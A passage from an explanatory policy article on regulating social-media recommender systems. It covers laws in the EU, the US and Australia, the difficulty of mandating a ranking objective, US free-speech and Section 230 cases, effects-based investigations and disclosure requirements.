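| EU Digital Services Act: duty to reduce risks | In force, with findings against TikTok still preliminary | Interface and data, and potentially the objective |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Data, by limiting reliance on engagement signals for children |
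| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Interface and user's choice |
| New York and California laws on minors' feeds | Passed in 2024 | Data, with a choice for parents |
| Australian Digital Duty of Care | Passed by Parliament | User's choice of feed, and interface features for minors |

### Why an objective is hard to mandate

A regulator can't observe users' utility any better than a company can, so a law ordering platforms to maximise it would have to accept a proxy, and the company would know far more than the regulator about that proxy's weaknesses. A platform could easily define "satisfaction" as the chance that someone watches a video to the end without complaining, and announce that it no longer ranks by engagement. Musk's stated goal for X already sounds much closer to utility than X's published weights are.

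American free-speech law is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed, and that a state can't interfere with such choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A law that required platforms to rank posts to reduce partisan hostility would probably be hard to defend in court for this reason.

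The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standard of the company's own. Perversely, a platform that ranks purely by predicted clicks may have a weaker free-speech claim than one that promotes posts it considers good for democracy. States might therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require a replacement.

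Companies that call their rankings speech risk losing protection under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. The Fourth Circuit reached a different result in a case against Meta in 2025.

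One response to these difficulties is to regulate a recommender's effects rather than its objective. In the November case against TikTok, the Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin reports that an official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators can establish that a feed keeps repeating harmful material without knowing what the system maximises.

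This approach works best for harms that people can agree on. A feed of self-harm videos is easier to condemn than two hours of forgettable comedy, even if the comedy wastes far more time across the population. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. This is a sensible protection against Goodhart's law, but it makes the Commission's work harder for outside researchers to check.

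Another option is to make companies disclose their objectives and test results, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes. American courts may block some of these requirements too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. Ranking weights and survey results are closer to plain facts, so a law requiring companies to disclose them would have a better chance of surviving in court.

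Disclosure would also make relabelling riskier. If a company tells the public that it ranks for satisfaction while its launch records show that it rewards time spent, a regulator with access to those records can charge it with misleading consumers. The regulator would only have to prove that the statement was false, which is much easier than proving what users value.
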